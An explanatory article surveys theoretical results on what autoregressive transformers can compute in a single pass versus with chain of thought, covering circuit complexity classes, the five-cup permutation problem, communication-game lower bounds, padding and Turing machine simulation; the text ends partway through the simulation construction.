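# What autoregressive next-token predictors can compute and learn: the theoretical results

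## What does it mean for a next-token predictor to compute a function?

A next-token predictor is a function that takes a sequence of symbols and returns the next one. It is autoregressive when each symbol it returns is added to the sequence and the function is run again. Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini write text this way. Since around 2020, theorists have studied these predictors as a model of computation, alongside older models like the Turing machine, and have proved theorems about which problems they can solve and how many training examples they need.

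Much of the theory concerns the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer that must answer immediately can do only shallow parallel computation, but it can run any algorithm if it may write out intermediate steps first. Much simpler predictors can also learn any efficiently computable function if their training examples show such steps. Stating these results exactly requires a definition of "compute", some facts about transformers and a short list of complexity classes.

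### The loop and the answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which in practice are words or pieces of words. In the theory, tokens can come from any finite set of symbols Σ, and Σ* is the set of all finite sequences of those symbols. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) defines a next-token generator as a function f: Σ* → Σ. To generate text from an input x, we compute f(x), append it to x, and repeat with the longer sequence. After T steps, the sequence is x followed by T new tokens.

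Joshi and colleagues treat the last of these tokens as the answer and the T − 1 tokens before it as intermediate thinking, usually called the chain of thought. The predictor computes a function g in T steps if, for every input x, the last token equals g(x). Under this definition, the chain doesn't have to make sense to a reader, because it matters only through its effect on the last token.

The number of steps T usually has to grow with the length of the input, so *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) allows t(n) steps for an input of n tokens. The paper studies yes-or-no problems, where the predictor accepts an input if the final token is a special "accept" symbol. This restriction loses little generality, because one can get a longer answer by asking for each bit separately.

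A real language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it often picks one at random according to those probabilities. Most of the theorems instead assume greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the same input always leads to the same output. Joshi and colleagues also require f to be the same at every step, a property they call time invariance. Real models have this property because they use the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to generate every token. An earlier theory by Eran Malach allowed a different predictor at each step, which increases the amount of training data needed to learn.

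### Five shuffled cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone reads out a list of n rearrangements and asks where each cup ends up. Five cups can be rearranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, and these rearrangements form the permutation group S5. The cup question is the word problem of S5, where the task is to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as carrying out a list g₁, g₂, …, gₙ in order. Here is a list of four rearrangements, with the row of cups shown after each.

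| Step | Rearrangement | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | Swap the cups in positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | Move the last cup to the front | E B A C D |
| 3 | Swap the cups in positions 2 and 4 | E C A B D |
| 4 | Move the cup in position 1 to 3, the one in 3 to 5, the one in 5 to 1 | D C E B A |

A next-token predictor can do the same. Its alphabet has one token for each rearrangement, one for each possible row, and a marker for the end of the list. The input is the list followed by the marker, which also stands for the starting row. At each step, f reads the current row from the last token, applies the next rearrangement on the list, and outputs the new row. In the example, the chain is BACDE, EBACD, ECABD, and the answer is DCEBA.

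Each turn of the loop is very easy, because f needs only two tokens of the text, the last one and the one exactly n places before it, plus a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries for combining them. Repeating f in the loop handles lists of any length. If T = 1, however, the predictor must output DCEBA directly after the marker, so f itself must combine the whole list in a single step.

Steps 1 and 2 together amount to one rearrangement, as do steps 3 and 4, and combining those two results gives the same answer as working through the list in order. For a list of 1,024 rearrangements, one person must do 1,023 combinations one after another, while a large team that combines neighboring pairs at the same time finishes in ten rounds. The number of rounds grows like the logarithm of the list's length n, but the number of layers in a transformer stays fixed as n grows.

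### Inside a transformer

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out the standard formal model of a transformer. The network first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of d numbers, by adding a vector that depends on the token to one that depends on its position. The embeddings then go through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

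Attention moves information between positions. The network multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of weights to get a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares the query q at that position with the key kⱼ of every position j up to i:

sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √(length of the key)

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sᵢ))

result = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αᵢvᵢ

The second line, the softmax function, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the values at the current and earlier positions. Later positions get no weight, which is called masking. If nearly all the weight falls on one position, attention works as a lookup, which the cup predictor needs to fetch the next rearrangement. If the weight spreads evenly, attention can measure the fraction of earlier tokens that have some property, which is a form of counting. A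 layer runs several of these attention operations, called heads, side by side and adds their results to the vector already at the current position. Many proofs idealize attention by having a head average only the values at the positions with the highest score.

The feed-forward part then processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, replaces negative numbers with zero, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds a second constant vector. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. One run through all the layers is a single pass and yields one new token.

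Within a layer the network can update all positions at once, so the only long sequence of operations in a single pass is the stack of layers. The number of layers, called the depth, is constant, so a network with 80 layers uses all 80 whether the text has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. Kolaitis and Sengupta stress that input length is not a parameter of the model, since the same weights define an output for inputs of every length, much as one computer program does.

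The theorems also depend on numerical precision. Unlimited precision lets a single number store unlimited information, but Kolaitis and Sengupta describe this assumption as widely seen as unrealistic. With a constant number of bits, an attention head cannot spread its weight evenly over a long text, because each of the n tokens would get weight 1/n, which eventually rounds to zero. Most of the work therefore assumes log precision, where the number of bits is proportional to the logarithm of the text length. For a million tokens, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so each number gets a small multiple of 20 bits. Merrill and Sabharwal adopt this assumption because it gives the network just enough precision to represent positions in the text and sums over them.

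### Turing machines, circuits and six classes of problems

Theorists describe how powerful such a network is by comparing it with two older models. One is the Turing machine, which has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of internal states. A fixed table specifies, for each state and symbol, what the head writes, where it moves and which state the machine enters next. The Turing machine formalizes step-by-step computation and can compute anything an ordinary program can.

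A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Its size is how many gates it has. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on the way from an input to the output, which corresponds to the circuit's parallel running time. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. Circuits are a suitable model of transformers because each transformer layer corresponds to a few levels of gates.

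Limiting depth alone doesn't rule out any function, because a circuit with only a few levels can compute any yes-or-no function of n bits by checking the input against every accepted pattern. Such a circuit may need around 2ⁿ gates, so the interesting classes also limit size to some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

| Class | What solves the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers |
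| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two binary numbers |
| NC1 | Circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows like log n | The five-cup problem |
| L | Turing machines whose working memory grows like log n | Deciding whether two points in a network of two-way roads are connected |
| P | Turing machines that finish in a polynomial number of steps | Working out what a given circuit outputs on a given input |
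| P/poly | Polynomial-size circuits of any depth, with no condition on how anyone finds them | Everything in P, and some problems that no program can solve |

Definitions of the circuit classes AC0, TC0 and NC1 usually include a uniformity condition, which requires that a simple program be able to produce the circuit for any given n. With that condition, the inclusions among the classes are as follows, where ⊊ marks an inclusion known to be strict and ⊆ marks one that might be an equality.

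AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P ⊊ P/poly

TC0 is contained in NC1 because two-input gates can count n bits in depth proportional to log n, so they can replace each majority gate. NC1 is contained in logarithmic space because a machine can evaluate an NC1 circuit by following one path at a time, and remembering its place on a path of length log n takes about log n bits. Logarithmic space is contained in P because a machine with that little memory has only polynomially many configurations, so it either stops within polynomial time or repeats itself forever.

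The leftmost inclusion is strict because AC0 circuits cannot compute majority, which follows from a theorem that Furst, Saxe and Sipser published in 1984. The rightmost inclusion is strict because the nth circuit in a P/poly family may output a fixed bit regardless of its input. That bit may record whether the nth computer program ever halts, which no algorithm can determine in general.

The method of combining neighbors in rounds puts the cup problem in NC1, since each round needs only a constant number of gate levels. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the problem is also complete for NC1, which means that every other problem in NC1 can be turned into a cup problem by a very simple rewriting of the input. If constant-depth circuits with majority gates could solve the cup problem, they could therefore solve everything in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states the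 theorem for every finite nonsolvable group, which is roughly a group that cannot be built up from commutative pieces. Five is the smallest number of cups whose rearrangements form such a group, and TC0 circuits can solve the problem for four or fewer.

### Which separations were still open in December 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody has announced a proof that TC0 differs from NC1, or even that TC0 differs from P. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC0 differs from P as an open question. In September, *Ceiling of a Task* still relied on TC0 differing from NC1 as a "standard conjecture".

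Those dates matter because AI systems settled many old problems in complexity theory that autumn. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reported that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October. One of them proves that random bits add nothing to what a machine can do with logarithmic memory. In November both Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. (NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, though perhaps hard to find.) The proof concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers, and these may be much weaker than circuits that operate on bits. Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the result does not give a technique for separating the traditional classes.

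Progress on ordinary circuits has been much slower. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, describes a new lower bound for checking whether all items in a list are different. The bound is n times a power of log n, the first for a problem of this kind to grow faster than the input size. The standard way to separate TC0 from NC1 would need a bound larger than every polynomial, but only for constant-depth circuits.

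Most complexity theorists believe TC0 is smaller than NC1, but such beliefs can be wrong. The exponential time hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle, takes time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0, and researchers had derived many other hardness results from it. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts how OpenAI proved it false in October 2026. A theorem that rules out the cup problem for some kind of network "unless TC0 = NC1" likewise depends on an unproven belief, that the two classes differ.

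Experts also disagree about how soon P ≠ NP might be proved. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026), while Aaronson feels that one "is not far" (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). Such a proof would not by itself separate TC0 from P.

### Whether weights exist, and whether training finds them

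"Transformers can solve the cup problem" could mean that some setting of the weights solves it, that training finds such a setting, or that a particular trained model solves it. People often confuse these claims.

Expressivity concerns whether suitable weights exist. To prove a positive result, a theorist usually chooses the weights by hand, which leaves open whether training would find them. Negative results are much stronger. When Merrill and Sabharwal describe limits that hold "even with ideal parameters", they mean that no data set or training method would help. That strength also makes negative results hard to prove. Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity that to prove P ≠ NP, one would have to show that every possible set of weights fails on a problem such as finding a large group of mutual friends in a social network, and that every other kind of efficient algorithm fails too.

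Learnability concerns what a learner can find from examples. Joshi and colleagues fix a class of predictors and assume that an unknown member f* of the class produces the correct answers. The learner receives m inputs, drawn at random from some distribution, and information about what f* does on them. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a predictor that gives the wrong final answer with probability at most ε on new inputs from the same distribution. This must hold for every distribution and every f* in the class. The sample complexity is the number m that suffices.

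The definition has two versions. In answer-only training, each example consists of an input and the final token, such as the list of four rearrangements and the row DCEBA. In step-supervised training, each example also includes the chain, here the rows BACDE, EBACD and ECABD. Both versions measure only whether the learner's final answer is correct. Sample complexity doesn't include computing time, so a modest number of examples may be enough to identify a good predictor even when finding it takes impractically long.

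How a particular trained model behaves is an empirical question. If the model solves the cup problem on every list, then weights that solve it exist. Such weights may exist even if the model fails, because training may not have found them or the training data may have contained too few cup problems.

### What "for every n" means for one finite model

The complexity classes describe what happens as n grows without limit, but a real model has a fixed context window, the longest text it can handle. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. Only finitely many inputs fit in that window, so in principle a table could list the correct answer to each. For cup lists of length 10 alone, the table would need 120¹⁰ entries, or about 6 × 10²⁰. Formally, any problem with finitely many inputs is even in AC0, so we cannot draw direct conclusions about one model with one window from a complexity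 class.

A negative theorem shows that a network with fixed weights must make a mistake at some length as the lists get longer. It usually doesn't specify that length, so the first mistake might come at 20 rearrangements or at 20 million. *Ceiling of a Task* adds that the standard conjecture guarantees failures at infinitely many lengths, but that a stronger assumption is needed to guarantee failure at every sufficiently large length.

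Logarithms also grow slowly. Combining neighboring pairs takes ten rounds for about a thousand rearrangements and only twenty for about a million. A network with enough layers for twenty rounds could therefore handle a list of about a million in one pass, even if no network of constant depth can handle all lists. In practice, such a theorem is mainly about scaling. Handling longer and longer problems of this kind requires adding layers, enlarging the network in some other way, or letting it write out more steps.

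Positive theorems also need to be checked for what grows with n. Under log precision, the weights stay the same for all n, but the arithmetic becomes more precise as the text gets longer, which doesn't happen on any actual chip. Some constructions also let d, the length of the embedding vectors, grow with n. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can capture all of TC0 in a single pass if d may grow polynomially. Each text length then has its own network, as in a family of circuits. Unless a single program can produce all of these networks, the natural comparison is with P/poly, not with P.

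## What can a transformer not compute in a single pass?

In a single pass, a transformer of fixed depth and log precision can solve only problems in TC0, the class for constant-depth circuits with majority gates. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved this in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* by converting the network into such a circuit one layer at a time. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as most complexity theorists believe, no such transformer can track the five cups through lists of every length. Other limits need no unproven assumption, but they apply only to one type of task and to networks that are small compared with their input.

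### Turning layers into circuits

Log precision makes the proof possible because it keeps tables small. The vector at each position has a fixed number of entries, so it takes up c log n bits for some constant c and has at most 2^(c log n) = nᶜ possible values. Any function of that vector therefore fits in a table with nᶜ rows. A circuit can store the table with one AND gate for each row, which checks for that row's bit pattern, and one OR gate for each output bit, which takes input from the AND gates of the rows where that bit is 1. The circuit has depth 3, counting the NOT gates at the bottom. With n = 1,024 and c = 2, the vector has 20 bits and the table has about a million rows.

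A layer then becomes a circuit in five stages:

1. For every pair of positions i and j, a table gives the attention weight of j for i before normalization (depth 3).
2. For every i, an adding circuit sums these weights (depth s).
3. Tables divide each weight by the sum and multiply the result by the value vector at j (depth 3).
4. Another adding circuit sums the weighted vectors (depth s).
5. A table carries out the feed-forward part (depth 3).

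Each stage handles all positions in parallel, so a longer text needs more gates but no more depth. Only the two sums need majority gates, because they add values from the whole text. Majority gates can add n numbers of this size in constant depth, so s is a constant. With another table of depth 3 for the embeddings, a network of k layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)k. For 80 layers, the depth is 723 + 160s at any text length.

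The circuits must also meet the uniformity condition. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a Turing machine with logarithmic memory can print the circuit for any n, since the machine needs to store little more than counters for the current position and table row. The proof works for any attention formula and feed-forward function that such a machine can compute, so the bound still holds if those parts are redesigned within that limit.

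Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, give a shorter argument for a weaker bound. A program can compute any value in the last layer with a few nested loops over the positions, recomputing values from the layer below whenever it needs them instead of storing them. For a constant number of layers, this takes logarithmic memory, which places transformers in L, a class that contains TC0.

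### How precision and attention change the class

The table argument fails for more precise numbers because the tables grow faster than any polynomial. But Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, showed that softmax transformers stay within TC0 even with polynomially many bits per number, so the limit doesn't come from coarse arithmetic. Chiang instead uses the fact that TC0 circuits can multiply and divide such long numbers directly, and can approximate the exponential function by adding the first terms of its series. The result also covers idealized attention that averages the highest-scoring positions using exact fractions, provided the network has no layer normalization (a step that rescales each vector). Chiang's uniformity condition is also stricter than logarithmic memory, because a program must be able to determine any detail of the circuit in time proportional to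 log n.

Transformers can solve fewer problems at lower precision. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if numbers have a constant number of bits and are rounded after every addition, transformers can solve only problems in AC0, where circuits have no majority gates. The cup problem is provably outside AC0, so these transformers can't solve it, and this result doesn't depend on any conjecture. Real chips use a constant number of bits, but 16 bits are enough to tell 65,536 positions apart, so log precision may still be the better model for texts of moderate length.

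*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) describes exactly what constant-precision softmax transformers can compute when they have no position information and each position attends only to earlier ones. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. These transformers can do exactly what a finite automaton can do if it never returns to a state it has left. This excludes tracking the cups, whose rows keep recurring, and even checking brackets that are nested to a limited depth. In training experiments, networks handled longer strings perfectly for languages inside this class and consistently made errors for languages outside it.

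Michael Hahn began this line of research in 2020 by proving that transformers cannot compute parity if each head attends to a single position. Parity is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a later generalization, that such transformers stay within AC0 at any precision. Parity lies outside AC0. But two layers of softmax attention can compute parity, as Chen, Peng and Wu point out in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024). Roughly, the first layer can count the ones by averaging, and the second can look up the position with that number, whose embedding shows whether the number is odd.

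| Attention | Bits per number | Upper bound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each head picks one position | Any | AC0 | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Softmax | Constant | AC0 | Li and colleagues |
| Softmax | Proportional to log n | TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Softmax | Polynomial in n | TC0 | Chiang |

### Problems that are out of reach if the classes differ

A transformer cannot solve a problem in one pass if the problem lies outside TC0. Nobody has proved that the problems of most interest lie outside it, so theorists rely on complete problems, such as the cups problem, which is complete for NC1. If a transformer could solve a complete problem in a single pass, every problem in that class would be in TC0.

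All the examples in the following table except the cups come from Merrill and Sabharwal, Peng and colleagues, and Chiang. NL contains the problems that a machine with logarithmic memory can solve if it may guess and at least one of its possible runs must succeed.

| Problem | Complete for | One pass can solve it only if |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the five cups | NC1 | TC0 = NC1 |
| Evaluating a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) | NC1 | TC0 = NC1 |
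| Deciding whether two-way roads connect two points | L | TC0 = L |
| Deciding whether one-way roads lead from one point to another | NL | TC0 = NL |
| Working out a given circuit's output | P | TC0 = P |
| Deciding whether any choice of true and false satisfies a logical formula | NP | TC0 = NP |

Each class in the table contains the ones above it, so the assumptions get safer toward the bottom. If TC0 equals NC1, the first two limits disappear, but the others could still hold. All of these limits rule out only solving a problem correctly on every input, so a transformer might still get most inputs right.

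The cup problem requires simulating a finite automaton with one state for each of the 120 possible orders of the cups. Every language that a finite automaton recognizes is either NC1-complete or in ACC0, which is AC0 with extra gates that count modulo a fixed number. Chiang combines this with other results to show that transformers with averaging attention and suitable position information can recognize every such language in ACC0, and none of the NC1-complete ones unless TC0 = NC1. In a single pass, such a transformer can therefore compute the day of the week after a long list of one-day steps, but it probably can't track five cups.

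Merrill and Sabharwal list solving Ax = b as P-complete, which is correct if the unknowns must be nonnegative. In that case, a transformer cannot solve the problem in a single pass unless TC0 = P. Without this condition, fast parallel algorithms can solve such systems, so the problem is unlikely to be P-complete, although theorists still expect it to lie outside TC0. Peng and colleagues consider systems in which all arithmetic is modulo 2. A transformer can solve these in a single pass only if L equals Mod 2L, which is believed to be a larger class than L.

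### The parallelism tradeoff

TC0 contains the problems that a computer could solve in constant time with enough processors working in parallel. Transformers fit this description by design, since parallel hardware can process all positions of a training text at once. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest a "parallelism tradeoff", in which any architecture as parallelizable as the transformer will have similar limitations. Since training at massive scale depends on parallelism, they see this as a potential weakness of scaling.

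They call the idea speculative. If "as parallelizable" means constant depth and polynomially many simple operations, the claim is close to a definition of TC0. It is still open whether every architecture trainable at scale must be parallel in this strict sense. A network whose depth grows very slowly with the length of the text is still highly parallel, and such networks can solve the cup problem. The tradeoff also applies only to a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their setup excludes models that read their own earlier output.

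Merrill and Sabharwal suggest, without evidence, that the restriction could even help by steering training toward functions that are easier to learn. They also propose using transformers to test conjectures about circuits. If a trained transformer generalized perfectly to harder instances of a problem like the cups, that would be some evidence that the problem is in TC0 after all.

### One layer cannot compose two large functions

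Peng and colleagues proved a limit without relying on an unproven conjecture. Their prompts list two kinds of facts, such as "the mother of John is Helen" and "Helen is a doctor", and then ask for the profession of John's mother. Answering requires function composition. If g gives each person's mother and f gives each person's profession, the answer is f(g(x)), where x is John. The layer must produce this answer at the token "John".

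One layer has trouble with this because the second lookup depends on the first. At the token "John", an attention head can search for the sentence about John's mother. It would need Helen's name to search for the sentence about her, but the name reaches that token only after the layer's attention step. A second layer could then use the name.

The proof turns this into a game with three players. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and all three know x. Faye and Grace may not talk to each other, but each can send a message to Xavier, who must announce f(g(x)). Grace's message can be as long as she likes, so she can tell Xavier the value g(x). Faye doesn't know that value, so her message has to let Xavier work out f at any of the n possible values.

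There are nⁿ functions from n items to n items, so specifying f completely takes log₂(nⁿ) = n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two different functions produce the same message. These functions differ on some item z, and if g(x) = z, Xavier cannot know which answer is right.

A transformer layer would let Faye get by with a short message. The output of an attention head is one sum divided by another, and each sum splits into the parts that come from Faye's, Grace's and Xavier's tokens:

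output = (F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

Faye can compute F and F′ and send them to Xavier. F is a vector with d entries and F′ is a single number, so for H heads and p bits per number the message has H(d + 1)p bits. Grace sends G and G′, and Xavier combines everything to get the layer's output. If the layer always composed the functions correctly, Faye could therefore always succeed with H(d + 1)p bits. This is impossible when

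n log n > H(d + 1)p.

For a layer with 96 heads, d = 128 and 16-bit numbers, the message has 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. n log n exceeds this from about n = 14,350, when the prompt has to list at least 28,700 facts. The theorem then shows that the layer gives a wrong answer with probability at least R / (3n log n) for random functions and queries, where R is the amount by which n log n exceeds H(d + 1)p. This lower bound is tiny just above n = 14,350, rises to about 10% at n = 20,000 and about 29% at n = 100,000, and never exceeds a third.

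Peng and colleagues observe that g hardly matters in the proof, since Xavier is given its value. The same argument applies to a list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at the last token. In one layer, that token's query cannot depend on the earlier name "Einstein".

A layer probably fails sooner than the bound implies, because the bound lets the players use any code, while attention can send only weighted sums. But the bound covers only a single layer, and GPT-3, whose layers have the dimensions in the example, has 96. Peng and colleagues suspect that deeper transformers share the weakness, but their proof does not extend to two layers.

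### Several layers and a line of players

Chen and colleagues proved the first unconditional limit for transformers with any constant number k of layers. Their task chains k functions. The query supplies numbers w₁, …, wₖ, and the transformer must compute i₁ = f₁(w₁), then i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), and so on up to iₖ. The prompt lists the functions from fₖ down to f₁, followed by the query, and the functions near the start of the prompt are much larger than those near the end.

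This order makes masking a serious limitation. Information can only move forward through the text, so the positions that describe fₖ can never receive the input to fₖ. Positions in the middle could combine neighboring functions in advance, but the query numbers come later in the text, so the combined result would have to cover every possible query.

The proof again uses a game. The players line up in text order, each holding one piece of the prompt, and the last player holds the query. There is one round for each layer. In each round, every player shows all their information to the players earlier in the line and gets a reply from each. Each reply can contain at most 2Hdp bits for every token held by the player receiving it. Players keep the replies they get but forget what later players showed them. This reproduces masking, which prevents the vector at an early token from depending on later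 tokens. After k rounds, the last player must announce the answer.

Any k-layer transformer that solves the task would give the players a winning strategy, because they could split its attention sums between them as Faye, Grace and Xavier did. Chen and colleagues show that no such strategy exists if messages are short. They follow the game round by round and track a large set of inputs for the early players that all lead to the same messages to the later players. After k rounds, this set still contains two versions of fₖ that require different answers, and the last player cannot tell them apart.

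The theorem states that a transformer with k layers fails whenever

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4k)).

With one more layer, for a total of k + 1, a transformer can solve the task with a constant number of heads and with d and p growing only like powers of log n. A transformer without masking needs only about log k layers, since its positions can exchange information in both directions.

However, the condition never holds at practical sizes. For two layers the exponent is 2⁻⁸ = 1/256, so for a prompt of one million tokens the right-hand side is 1,000,000^(1/256), or about 1.06. Hdp would have to be 1, which means a single head with one-dimensional vectors and one-bit numbers, and the paper rules this out by assuming at least log n bits. For the layer in the earlier example, Hdp is 196,608, so with two such layers the theorem would apply only to prompts of more than 10¹³⁵⁵ tokens. Real two-layer transformers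 may fail on far shorter prompts, but this proof doesn't show that.

The theorem matters mainly because it does not depend on an unproven conjecture. Theorists had suspected that proving such a result would take a breakthrough on circuits. The best lower bounds for TC0 circuits show only that some problems need slightly more than n wires, while even one attention layer compares about n² pairs of positions. Chen and colleagues confirm that this obstacle is real for transformers without masking, where a comparable bound would imply major new results about circuits. Their proof avoids the obstacle by relying on masking. It does not address whether TC0 and NC1 differ, because for any constant k the task is easy for a slightly deeper transformer.

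### Depth that grows with the logarithm of the length

The TC0 proof depends on the number of layers staying fixed. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton on inputs of length n if the number of layers grows like log n. The construction is a looped transformer, which runs the same block of eight layers about log₂ n times, followed by nine final layers. Because the block is reused, the weights do not change with the length of the input. The transformer solves the cup problem by combining neighboring rearrangements in rounds.

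If the layers may differ from one another, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 of them are enough for strings of n symbols, where the brackets mean rounding up. This expressivity result gives concrete lengths for ordinary networks. A 32-layer transformer can handle any automaton on strings of up to 64 symbols, which takes 29 layers, and an 80-layer transformer can handle up to 262,144 symbols, which takes 77. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.)

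A transformer can handle road networks in a similar way. In each round, it checks for every pair of points i and j whether some point m has a short enough path from i to m and another from m to j. The length of the paths it can detect doubles with each round. A round takes two layers and the rest of the construction takes 18, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for about two billion. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the limits at 80 layers as "practically unbounded". But for n points, the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about two million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for two billion.

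Making the network wider helps much less. If the depth stays fixed and the width grows polynomially in n, the transformer can still solve only problems in TC0, as long as a machine with logarithmic memory can compute its weights. Solving the cup problem this way would therefore require the width to grow faster than any polynomial in n, unless TC0 = NC1.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested both predictions on a variant of the cup problem that uses only the 60 rearrangements of five objects that amount to an even number of swaps. They trained ordinary transformers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 rearrangements and measured how many rearrangements each network could track with at least 95% accuracy. With a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, every 4.8 layers added doubled the number that the best networks could track, which is close to the four layers per doubling in the theoretical construction.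 With six layers and widths from 128 to 1,024, doubling the width added only about seven rearrangements.

Transformers whose depth grows as log n, where n is the input length, still cannot solve P-complete problems, such as working out a circuit's output, unless NC = P. NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth at most some power of log n.

### Blank tokens

Appending blank tokens to the input also gives a transformer more computation. The network still runs once, but it computes at more positions. It can process the blanks in parallel because they are all known in advance, whereas each token in a chain of thought depends on the ones before it.

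Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Earlier proofs had shown only that they cannot go beyond TC0. The proof uses a logical description of TC0, in which every problem corresponds to a formula built from phrases such as "there is a position i" and "for most pairs of positions i and j", where the variables stand for positions in the input. If the formula has k variables and the input has length n, there are nᵏ ways to assign positions to the variables, and each assignment gets its own blank token. The transformer then evaluates the formula from the inside out, one level per layer.

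With one blank token for each triple, a transformer can determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero modulo some large number. Each blank token can fetch its three numbers and check their sum. A later layer averages the results, and the answer is yes if the average is above zero. A list of 100 numbers requires a million blank tokens, but longer lists don't require more layers.

Padding therefore increases the width of the computation but not its serial depth. Unless TC0 = NC1, a padded transformer still cannot solve the cup problem with any polynomial number of blanks. Experiments with filler tokens in trained models have had mixed results.

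Padding also makes the theory less sensitive to details of the model. Li and colleagues had earlier reached all of TC0 by letting the embedding vectors grow with the input, whereas a padded transformer can use the same weights for every input length. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that padded transformers reach AC0 with constant precision and TC0 with growing precision, largely regardless of the type of attention and the width of the model. Without padding, these choices can change which problems a transformer can solve.

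Padding and looping can also be combined. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a padded transformer whose block repeats about (log n)ʳ times solves exactly the problems in TCʳ, which allows circuits of depth (log n)ʳ with majority gates. Together, the classes TCʳ for all r make up NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Padded, looped transformers can therefore solve every problem in NC, including the cup and road-network problems, but they cannot solve everything in P unless NC = P.

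## How does writing out steps let a transformer run any algorithm?

A transformer can run any algorithm by simulating a Turing machine and writing one token for every step the machine takes. A Turing machine overwrites the cells of its tape, but a language model can only add tokens to the end of its text. In the proofs, each token records only what changed in that step, and the transformer uses attention to work out from these records which symbol the machine has to read next. Copying out the whole tape after each step would also work, but it would take as many tokens per step as the tape has cells in use.

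### A log of changes

Joshi and colleagues give the simplest version. Their tape has cells numbered by the integers, and each cell holds 0, 1 or a blank. A machine with S states has a transition table with 3S rows, one for each combination of a state and a symbol under the tape head. A token is a triple of the new state, the symbol written and the move (−1 for left, 0 for staying put, +1 for right). The alphabet therefore has S × 3 × 3 = 9S tokens, however long the machine runs.

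The input uses the same format. The start token records writing a blank to cell 0 and moving right, and each later input token records writing one digit and moving right, as if the machine had written the input itself. The whole text is therefore a complete log of writes to the tape.

The transformer computes the next token from the current state, the symbol under the tape head and the transition table. The state is in the last token and the table is in the weights. The symbol is harder to find, because no token records the head's position and the last write to that cell may be thousands of tokens back. The transformer retrieves the symbol with two rounds of attention.

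The first round finds the tape head by adding up the moves. If mⱼ is the move in token j, the position of the tape head after token i is

nposᵢ = m₁ + m₂ + … + mᵢ

Attention computes averages, so attending evenly to the first i tokens gives the average of their moves, nposᵢ / i. A second attention operation averages a value that is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else, which gives 1/i. Dividing the first result by the second gives nposᵢ. Subtracting token i's own move gives posᵢ, the cell that token i wrote to.

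The second round looks for the latest token that wrote to the cell now under the tape head. It gives every token j after the start token the score

−2(npos − posⱼ)² − 1/j

where npos is the current position of the tape head. The start token always gets −1. Joshi and colleagues use hard attention, the idealized kind that puts all its weight on the highest score.

If token j wrote to the right cell, the squared term is zero and the score is −1/j, between −1/2 and 0. If it wrote to any other cell, the positions differ by at least 1 and the score is below −2. The term −1/j therefore matters only among tokens that wrote to the right cell, and the most recent of these scores highest because it has the largest j. If no later token has written to the cell, the start token has the highest score, −1, and its symbol is the blank that an untouched cell should contain.

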